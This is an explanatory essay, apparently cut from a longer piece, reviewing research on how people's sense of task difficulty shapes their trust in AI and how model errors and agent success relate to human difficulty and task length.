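The evidence that presentation affects adoption is stronger than the evidence about why. The black box also made people less confident in AI generally, and participants' final estimates suggest that this may explain most of the effect. By the end, the Morgan group thought the AI solved 71% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones, so they had learned that human difficulty made no difference to its performance. But they thought people solved 72% of the easy problems, so they must have seen almost no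 disadvantage in giving those to Morgan. The black-box group's estimates for the easy problems were 61% for AI and 69% for people, which made people the clear choice. The effect remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial beliefs, but that doesn't rule out a difference in confidence that persisted through the 60 rounds.

More than half of the Morgan group also settled on the split that full projection rules out. The theorem describes an extreme case, and most participants were far from it after 60 rounds of feedback. Those who gave Morgan everything lost little, since they could expect 13.2 correct answers instead of 14.4.

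In an earlier, larger run with 309 participants, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran the experiment again with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions comes from 117 people and follows a change the researchers made after seeing the first results.

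### Trust after a strange mistake

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that the site's staff have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sensible answer to a different question. Two parents asked it for the best car seat. It told one where in the car to install a seat, and discussed brands of baby food with the other. Neither answer helps, but it is easier to imagine a person making the mistake about installation.

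Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real exchanges like this one. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair about equally useless, but one a more understandable mistake than the other. The researchers then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two failures. Half saw the understandable failures and half the odd ones.

Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the odd failures than after the understandable ones. At the end, 39% of those who had seen odd failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to a collection of parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable failures. Few people used Dewey in the following three weeks, but the difference was in the same direction, with 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) using it and 3.3% of the second (about 15).

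Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd failure gives parents no extra information about Dewey, which always picks the closest match by its own measure of similarity. But they didn't test whether odd failures go along with more failures overall. The two kinds of answer also weren't perfectly matched for usefulness. The median ratings were the same, but the odd answer had the lower average in all five pairs. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and the analysis adjusts for usefulness, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The experiment also concerns how human-like a mistake looks, which is related to difficulty but not the same.

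In an interview in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could account for these reactions in training by penalising most heavily the mistakes that most damage trust. This would help users if it moved errors onto tasks where people expect them, but if it only made wrong answers look more reasonable, users would trust the system more and catch fewer of its mistakes.

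Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, found similar reactions long before chatbots. In two experiments, participants searched for targets using an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. When the aid failed on easy trials, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They did worse overall than participants whose aid failed only on difficult trials, because they rejected its advice where they most needed it.

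A different explanation is that people notice more of a machine's mistakes on easy items. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), 225 participants judged programs that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they were about a laptop or a jacket. A request for pockets and a hood is plainly about a jacket, while a plan to buy a cheap new one could be about either. The researchers made up the answers for three of the programs so that each was right 73% of the time and they differed only in which sentences they got wrong. Participants thought a program was less accurate when it got easy sentences wrong than when it got difficult or impossible ones wrong.

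Papenmeier and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that people overlook errors they can't recognise. This explanation doesn't assume that people have a theory of ability, since errors they don't notice can't affect their opinion. It also fits another of their results. Participants thought a program that was always right was less accurate on a mixture of sentences than on easy sentences alone, presumably because they mistook some correct answers to ambiguous sentences for errors.

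Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each ChatGPT answer was right, so failure to notice mistakes can't explain their results. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users which answers are right, and the two effects would reinforce each other because users notice more of the mistakes on easy tasks and also infer more from each one. They may miss errors on hard tasks, so a system that fails mainly on hard tasks could look more reliable than it is.

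### An experiment where easy mistakes mattered little

This suggests that a tool that fails at easy tasks should lose users faster than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered that prediction but did not confirm it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

In one experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool draw diagrams from written instructions. Each participant saw it attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to arrangements of seven boxes with a fork or some other complication. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The computer picked a random price each time, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price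 and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time, and doesn't mind risk, should bid $0.25.

Participants bid less the more errors they had seen, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen errors on hard diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

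This is weaker evidence against projection than it appears. Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their results are still compatible with one of around 3 cents, which is as much as bids fell when the number of errors rose from one to three. Dreyfuss and Raux's results don't imply a large effect either. In their experiment, expectations fell about 5 points further after an easy failure than after a hard one, and 5% of a $0.50 reward is 2.5 cents. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the number of errors differed, but the two sets of results may be consistent.

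The effect may have been smaller with diagrams, and Anthis and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's errors match what users expect, from clarity, which is how sure users are about what the tool can and can't do. A calculator is unlike a person, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. People still rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. The diagram tool's pattern of errors was clear in both versions. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so they could learn that the tool failed at one end of the range, even when it unexpectedly failed on the simple ones.

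Anthis and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and their experiment can't test it because the two patterns were about equally clear. They suggest a follow-up in which some participants see errors that occur at random or that depend on a feature people are unlikely to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect an unclear pattern to put people off more than an unexpected one.

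Another possibility is that the diagrams differed too little in how hard they are for people. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but hardly anyone would fail at it, whereas around 80% of people failed Dreyfuss and Raux's hard problems. Participants may therefore not have found a failure on a simple diagram much more shocking than a failure on a complex one. Averaging the bids could also have hidden an effect. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard, and a participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple ones could have bid less for those and more for the complex ones. The average would hardly change, even though the participant took difficulty into account.

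Bids may also be a poor measure of opinion. Anthis and colleagues asked participants, before and after the experiment, how useful they expected AI to be, and these answers did depend on which diagrams the tool had got wrong (p = 0.036). So easy errors may lower people's opinion of AI without much changing what they will pay to use it.

People may also project human difficulty onto AI less as they learn more about it. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating. Only 24% of the people who predicted ChatGPT's performance in mathematics in late 2023 had ever used AI, so a similar experiment today might find a flatter slope.

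If clarity is what counts, telling users where a tool fails should help more than making its failures look human. The human-factors researchers recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's limits, and Dreyfuss and Raux think simple notes on where AI does well and badly could make users' expectations more accurate. Such information is easy to give for a tool that fails on three-box diagrams, but a general-purpose language model's weak spots rarely correspond to anything so visible, and even its developers could not list them all.

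## Choosing tasks for a model after seeing a few of its answers

People with a new chatbot usually try a few questions, look at the answers, and decide what else to trust it with. Their results depend on that decision as well as on the model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) concluded in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a more capable model can perform worse in practice than a less capable one, because people give it questions it can't answer.

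### Fixed questions and chosen questions

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. Vafa and colleagues write a model's score on such a test as

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question and f(x) is model f's answer to it. The function t equals 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the question's share of the test. The sign Σ means a sum over all questions, so the total is the fraction of the test that the model gets right.

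Outside a benchmark, people choose the questions, and their choice may depend on what they think of the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions people give to model f:

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

Switching to a different model can change the result in two ways, because the new model gives different answers and people ask it different things.

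In their example, a firm has equal numbers of questions in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. The firm's staff correctly conclude that A can do only arithmetic. But when they see B solve a multivariable problem, they assume it can do all three.

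| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the full set | 33% | 67% |
| Questions that staff give it | Arithmetic only | All three groups |
| Correct answers on those questions | 100% | 67% |

B has the higher error rate in use even though it is at least as good as A on every question, a relation Vafa and colleagues call dominance. They prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model dominates another, unless the better model is perfect or the weaker one gets everything wrong. They prove this by imagining users who give the better model a question it fails and the weaker model a question it can answer, so the proof doesn't show that reversals are common.

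B can be the better purchase despite its higher error rate. Out of 30 questions, A answers 10 correctly and leaves 20 for someone else, while B answers 20 correctly and 10 wrongly. If each right answer saves $1 and each wrong one costs $1, the two models are worth the same. B is worth more if a wrong answer costs less than $1, and A is worth more if it costs over $1.

### What one answer tells people about the next

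Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the way people extend their judgment of a model from one question to another. They write it as b(x|x′, f), a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that the model will answer a different question, x, correctly. If these beliefs tend to be right, people will choose suitable work for the model.

To measure the function, the researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover academic subjects, professional knowledge and reasoning puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

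Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed no beliefs. This is reasonable, since a model's knowledge of a television sitcom reveals little about its arithmetic, but it made random sampling wasteful. After each round, the researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and drew most of the next round from those. As a result, the data contain far more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

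The changes in belief were fairly predictable. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the researchers trained on the survey responses. It had an AUC of 0.81, meaning that 81% of the time it would rank a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a predictor given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. The 0.81 is probably too high, because the researchers took the test pairs from the 1% that their program rated most likely to change beliefs and the 1% it rated least likely.

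Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of a change in belief of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer probably would, which is what the ability model implies. One participant explained a change of mind by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

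After seeing a few answers, people seem better at predicting whether another person will get the next one right than whether a model will. In a smaller survey on school chemistry and logic puzzles, participants saw answers from both people and language models without knowing which were which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, they were correct more often about people than about models. The people they judged were more accurate when participants were more confident, but this relationship was less clear for models. The comparison is useful evidence because it uses participants' actual beliefs, but it covers only two subjects, and all the human answers came from 15 people.

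### When mistakes are expensive

The main result concerns high-stakes uses. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models at several of these thresholds. A model scored well if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong, with wrong answers counting α times as much. Four of the eight models are shown below.

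| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 performed best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, performed best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

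The gap is only 0.013 at 99%, but almost all the weight at that threshold is on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The figures imply that average confidence in those questions was just over 60% for both models. People would therefore be about equally mistaken, on average, about an error by GPT-4 and one by Alpaca. GPT-4 makes fewer errors, but the score is scaled in a way that removes this advantage. The score also doesn't measure results on the questions people would choose to give a model. With average confidence so low, someone who insisted on 99% would presumably use neither model for most of the questions it gets wrong.

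The researchers also simulated the beliefs in this test, drawing 500 random pairs of questions and using BERT to estimate what a person would think after seeing each model's answer to the first. Survey participants had judged unnamed systems, so the simulated person would judge Alpaca and GPT-4 the same after the same result. GPT-4 gets more of the first questions right, which raises confidence in it, even on questions it goes on to fail. Some of the reversal therefore results from the test's design. A real user who knew GPT-4's reputation might be even more overconfident, or might have learned where it fails.

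The pattern has some support beyond the one gap. At 99%, larger models generally scored lower, and GPT-4 also came last at that threshold under a second scoring method, though it still came first at 95%. But all the scores rely on the same simulated beliefs, so they aren't independent evidence, and Vafa and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

Stronger evidence comes from individual cases in which real participants gained confidence in the model and it then failed. Llama-2 kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match, then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. It also solved a problem about consumer spending but failed at basic arithmetic.

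Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with models from 2025 or 2026. These models fail less often, and people have had more practice with them, so the result could have changed in either direction. Vafa and colleagues expected the human generalization function to change as people learned more about language models. They studied only what people infer from a single answer, but most users have now seen hundreds.

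Newer research suggests that a short trial can still mislead. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated users handing over document work in 52 professional fields. Over long series of edits, even the leading models of the time corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were rare but severe, and they built up unnoticed. They got worse with longer documents and more rounds of editing, so a user who checked two or three edits to a short file could easily overestimate the model. Because the simulation had no human participants, it can't show how many users would make that mistake.

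Asking the model what it can do is not yet a reliable alternative. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model remained overconfident about its chances of success after repeatedly failing, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident. More capable models were not consistently better at judging their chances.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

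Experienced professionals can also misjudge where AI will help. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Its first version, released in September 2023, introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where AI makes it worse. Two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of that boundary.

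The consultants first did a task without AI so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a second task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it. For this second task, about half worked on 18 exercises in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. The rest advised a fictional chief executive on which of three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

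| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe exercises: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe exercises: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand advice: share correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand advice: persuasiveness and coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe exercises, AI raised the quality of consultants' work by about 32% on average and helped them work about 25% faster. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives a higher figure for quality, "as much as 40%". On the brand question, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. AI users who had training did worse than those who hadn't, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

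AI also made the advice more persuasive, even when the advice was wrong. The graders who scored persuasiveness did not know the correct answer. A busy manager reading a consultant's report is in a similar position, and could find it harder to catch a bad recommendation written with AI.

The 19-point loss comes from a single task, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised through several rounds of testing until consultants excelled at it and GPT-4 struggled. The loss is therefore not an estimate of how often AI harms consulting work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote on the blog One Useful Thing in 2023 that finding such a task "wasn't easy". The gain also comes from selected tasks, because the researchers tested the shoe exercises in advance to confirm that GPT-4 did them well.

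The experiment does show that skilled people with a financial incentive to do well can follow a model into an error they would probably have avoided alone, even when they are free to ignore its output. It is less clear whether the consultants followed GPT-4 because they misjudged how difficult the task was for it, since nobody asked them what they expected. The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be similarly complex, but the shoe exercises had no right answers, so there is no failure rate to compare with the 15.5% of unaided consultants who got the brand question wrong. GPT-4's success with the shoe exercises could not have misled anyone about the brand question, because no consultant did both. Some may have wanted to save effort, as AI users spent 18% to 30% less time on the brand question than unaided consultants.

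The version of GPT-4 in the experiment dates from April 2023, and models have improved a lot since. In an interview with Sana Labs, Mollick said that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had quickly removed weaknesses in tasks such as Olympiad mathematics and counting the r's in "strawberry". In December 2025, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that AI was good at very hard mathematics but still bad at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. There seems to be no published rerun of the brand question on a newer model. The question requires careful reading of one spreadsheet and a set of interviews, so a current model may well get it right.

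Experience with AI goes out of date as models improve. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to trust AI with mathematics would have been right at the time, but would now be doing a lot of unnecessary work if they still avoided using it for that.

### Trusting a model too little

The sum Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)) doesn't measure this kind of waste because it includes only the questions people give to the model. Someone who used model B only for arithmetic would score 100% while doing all the multivariable calculus by hand.

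Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model that counts both errors. A worker has a fixed number of hours, C. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up, after which the AI attempts it, and the worker spends t hours checking and correcting the result. The AI gets the project right with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale (roughly, how much computing power and data went into it) and α, unrelated to the cost ratio above, is how well scale translates into success on this kind of work. If the AI is wrong, the worker fixes the project with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is therefore

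(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More checking raises the success rate but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but must guess α, then picks the checking time that would be best if the guess were right.

Suppose the worker has 40 hours, setting up takes one hour, and the AI is really right 40% of the time. These invented figures give the following results:

| What the worker believes about the AI | Hours per project | Projects | Success rate | Successful projects |
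|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time (true) | 1.34 | 29.9 | 57% | 17.1 |
| Right 10% of the time | 1.99 | 20.1 | 78% | 15.6 |
| Right at least 50% of the time | 1.00 | 40.0 | 40% | 16.0 |

The sceptical worker has the highest success rate but the fewest successful projects. A manager who looked only at errors would praise this worker, even though the worker who never checks anything completes slightly more projects successfully.

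As AI improves, workers who underestimate it still benefit, though more slowly than they should, while workers who overestimate it can end up doing worse. With the same hours and set-up time, a worker without useful AI would complete 12.7 projects successfully. If that worker has an AI that is right 29% of the time but believes it is right 50% of the time, the worker stops checking, and the total falls to 11.6.

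An employer can even benefit when workers underestimate AI. The firm pays for AI on each project and the worker doesn't, so workers tend to take on more projects and check less than the firm would like. Workers who distrust the AI check more and start fewer projects, which can bring their choices closer to what the firm wants.

The worker in this model uses AI on every project, so under-use means too much checking. It doesn't include refusing to use AI at all, as Dreyfuss and Raux's firm that never tries AI does. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 industry report in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month to do a task by hand, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all. Those figures don't show that anyone misjudged the tools, because some of the workers may have been right to avoid them.

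Practice may not correct either mistake. People who overrule a machine often don't find out whether it was right, so a sceptic can remain sceptical for years. Overconfidence can also persist despite experience. Qi and Wang point to a METR experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them time. The slowdown may not apply to tools newer than the 2025 ones they used, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is harder to attribute to the technology.

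People also seem to trust algorithms less when more is at stake. In one experiment that Qi and Wang describe, 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions and 51% for more serious ones. Demanding more confidence before using a machine makes sense if the alternative is safe, as when a firm can leave a question unanswered without much harm. But a patient still needs a diagnosis, and if the alternative is a doctor who makes more mistakes than the machine, higher stakes are a reason to use the machine more.

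## Human difficulty and model errors in language and computer tasks

The risk of giving a model easy work depends on how often the model fails at it. In a September 2024 *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues measured that failure rate for 32 language models. The models came from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open project BLOOM, and together gave about 4.2 million answers. All of them are now obsolete, but the results provide a baseline for judging newer models.

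### Five sets of questions

The researchers wanted questions that ranged from simple to nearly impossible for people, so they put together five sets.

| Set | Task | Questions | Stand-in for human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within some distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
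| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as a list of a patient's drugs | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

The curve that converts each stand-in into an expected failure rate is logistic, meaning that it is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 100%. The three anagrams they print as examples all fit the curve

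expected failure rate = 100 / (1 + e^(2.62 − 0.376n))

where n is the number of letters. The rate reaches 50% at about seven letters, and each further letter raises the odds of failure by about 46%.

Few of the questions were easy in the everyday sense. Even a three-letter anagram scores 18, and a geography question about Toronto scores 92. Most people may therefore also get the easier geography questions wrong. The addition and anagram sets are better tests of whether models fail at things people can do.

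### Errors at the easy end

Human difficulty predicted these models' errors well, with high correlations in every case except BLOOM on addition, but the models still failed on some of the simplest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5, but mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. A safe low-difficulty region was therefore possible even in 2023, at least for multiple-choice questions on familiar material.

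Zhou and colleagues also scored each model's difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions got more questions right than the raw versions, which had learned only to predict text, but their concordance was lower. A model with a low score could still have a safe region if it were perfect on easy questions and then declined gradually, so error rates on easy questions are better evidence of whether a safe region exists.

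Wording also affected the error rate. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural ways, and some wordings that reduced errors on hard questions increased them on easy ones. A user who refines a prompt on difficult examples could get more wrong answers on routine ones without noticing.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do, so its findings about easy questions may not apply to them.

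### Guessing instead of declining

Most benchmarks score an answer as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues added a third category, avoidant, for refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that doesn't address the question. An avoidant answer doesn't help the user, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone.

The early GPT models avoided many questions, while GPT-4 avoided almost none. GPT-4 gave correct answers to some of the questions the early models had avoided, but plausible wrong answers to many others. Much of the early models' avoidance was rambling rather than caution, but users could see that the model had failed to answer. In the newer models, avoidance rarely increased with difficulty. They also made mistakes on easy questions, so users couldn't safely rely on them at any level of difficulty.

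In a second study with human participants, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people would catch these mistakes. Participants read a question and a model's answer, then marked the answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The most dangerous result, marking a wrong answer as correct, was rare only for easy sums and some of the anagrams. Participants could recognise hard questions, but they were no more likely to reject the answers to them. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 40% and people keep missing a third of its errors, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted rises from about 3% to 13%.

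Models now differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues tracked incorrect answers as a share of all incorrect and avoidant answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes nearly the same figure for its AA-Omniscience test and calls it the hallucination rate. It reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

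If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank them equally, even if their guessing rates differed. A model with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, so 28% of the answers it gave would be wrong. With a guessing rate of 4%, a model would give fewer than two wrong answers and decline the rest, so under 3% of its answers would be wrong.

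The Gemini models' low guessing rates show that modern training doesn't have to make models give wrong answers where they used to decline, as it did in the models Zhou and colleagues tested. However, a developer can also lower the guessing rate by making a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. The rate also doesn't show whether a model declines most often on questions that people find hard, so it can't establish that the model is reliable on easy ones.

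### Office work on a computer

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a more recent test of whether AI is reliable on tasks people find easy. It contains 108 computer jobs, such as claiming travel expenses using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs and earned 54.8% of the partial credit.

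Two people timed each job, and the researchers compared those times with the average partial credit that five models earned. They called a job hard for agents if the average was below 30% and easy if it was above 70%. The share of jobs that were hard for agents was 76.3% among those that take a person over two hours, 57.4% among those that take between 30 minutes and two hours, and 44.4% among those that take under 30 minutes. Jobs that took people longer were therefore more often hard for agents, but only 11.1% of the shortest jobs were easy for agents.

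The figure for short jobs is uncertain because the shortest group contains only nine of the 108 jobs. This is the only group size that fits the reported percentages, and it means that 44.4% is four jobs and 11.1% is one. With a sample this small, the true share of hard jobs among short ones of this kind could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The researchers also accepted only jobs with a realistic and complex workflow, so the nine are not typical of quick office tasks. Because the result is an average over five models, a job could count as hard even if the best agent did fairly well on it.

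Agents were also more likely to fully complete jobs that take people less time, but they still failed at most of the short ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the jobs that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison fully completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

On the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, so someone who gave it 100 such tasks would have to redo about 17.

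Some of the failures had little to do with how long the job would take a person. In a travel-booking job, an advertisement drifted across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked. In a purchasing job, a chat message changed the rules partway through, but the agent kept following the old ones. Some agents submitted an incomplete visa application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. A person might find each of these complications trivial. Developers have since released stronger models, so the June scores are probably out of date, but the examples show why a short job can still be hard for an agent.

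Experts' own ratings of difficulty can be unreliable too. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions about simulated computer networks that they had labelled easy, medium or hard in advance. Capable models routinely solved two of the three hard tasks, including tracing the route between two machines. But Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, got only 10% right on a task labelled easy, finding which devices had the most network addresses.

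The strongest models were nearly perfect on the easy tasks, though, so these labels were misleading mainly about weak models and about which of the hard tasks were actually hard. The labels also reflect how much reasoning the researchers thought a task needed, and nobody measured how often human administrators failed at the tasks.

### Time as a predictor

The best evidence that human difficulty is a useful guide comes from METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

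ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, or 2^(α/β) minutes. The horizon describes task difficulty in terms of the time a person needs, and an agent may finish much faster.

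AI models can finish increasingly long tasks, measured by the time a person would need. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with new tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

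A horizon of a week doesn't guarantee success on a ten-minute task. The figures below assume a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, an invented but plausible value.

| Success rate required | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 49 seconds |

On this curve, success improves steadily as tasks get shorter but never reaches 100%. An owner who needs 99.9% reliability could use the agent only for tasks that take a person less than a minute, even though it completes half of week-long tasks.

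The bottom rows are very uncertain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. A different curve could also fit the same data. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would then fail only 0.3% of 12-minute tasks. Later analyses, described in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), found that the apparent risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. At the low end of the range those analyses give for leading models, the same agent would fail almost 3% of 12-minute tasks. All these curves give 50% success at 40 hours, so the 50% horizon alone doesn't determine how often an agent fails short tasks.

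Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, because they have other features that human time doesn't measure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an agent attempted a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If human time fully determined an agent's chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%.

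The human times are rough. METR typically timed about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks in the earlier set it relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less robust, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

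The correlation is strong enough that *BRIDGE* (2026) reverses the method and estimates human completion times from models' results. Outside software, the correlation can be much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite one analysis that found little connection between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and another that found little connection across a broad range of economically valuable work. METR's new tests also include work where judgment matters more than length. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

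The time people take on a question can predict how much reasoning a model writes, even when the question has no right answer. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) extends a study first released in August 2025. In it, 1,854 people and six reasoning models compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Davidson made some choices harder by putting the same slur in both posts, so that people had to weigh other details. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

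When Davidson grouped the pairs by the kinds of language they contained, the correlation between people's average time and the models' average reasoning was 0.85 to 0.93. For individual decisions it was only 0.15 to 0.19, so one explains about 2% to 4% of the variation in the other. Individual response times vary for many reasons, including distraction, and averaging removes most of that noise. Human difficulty may therefore help a platform predict which types of post will need more reasoning, but it is a poor predictor for a single post. The study measured effort, so it can't show whether the models made worse decisions on the harder pairs.

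### When easy tasks are nearly safe

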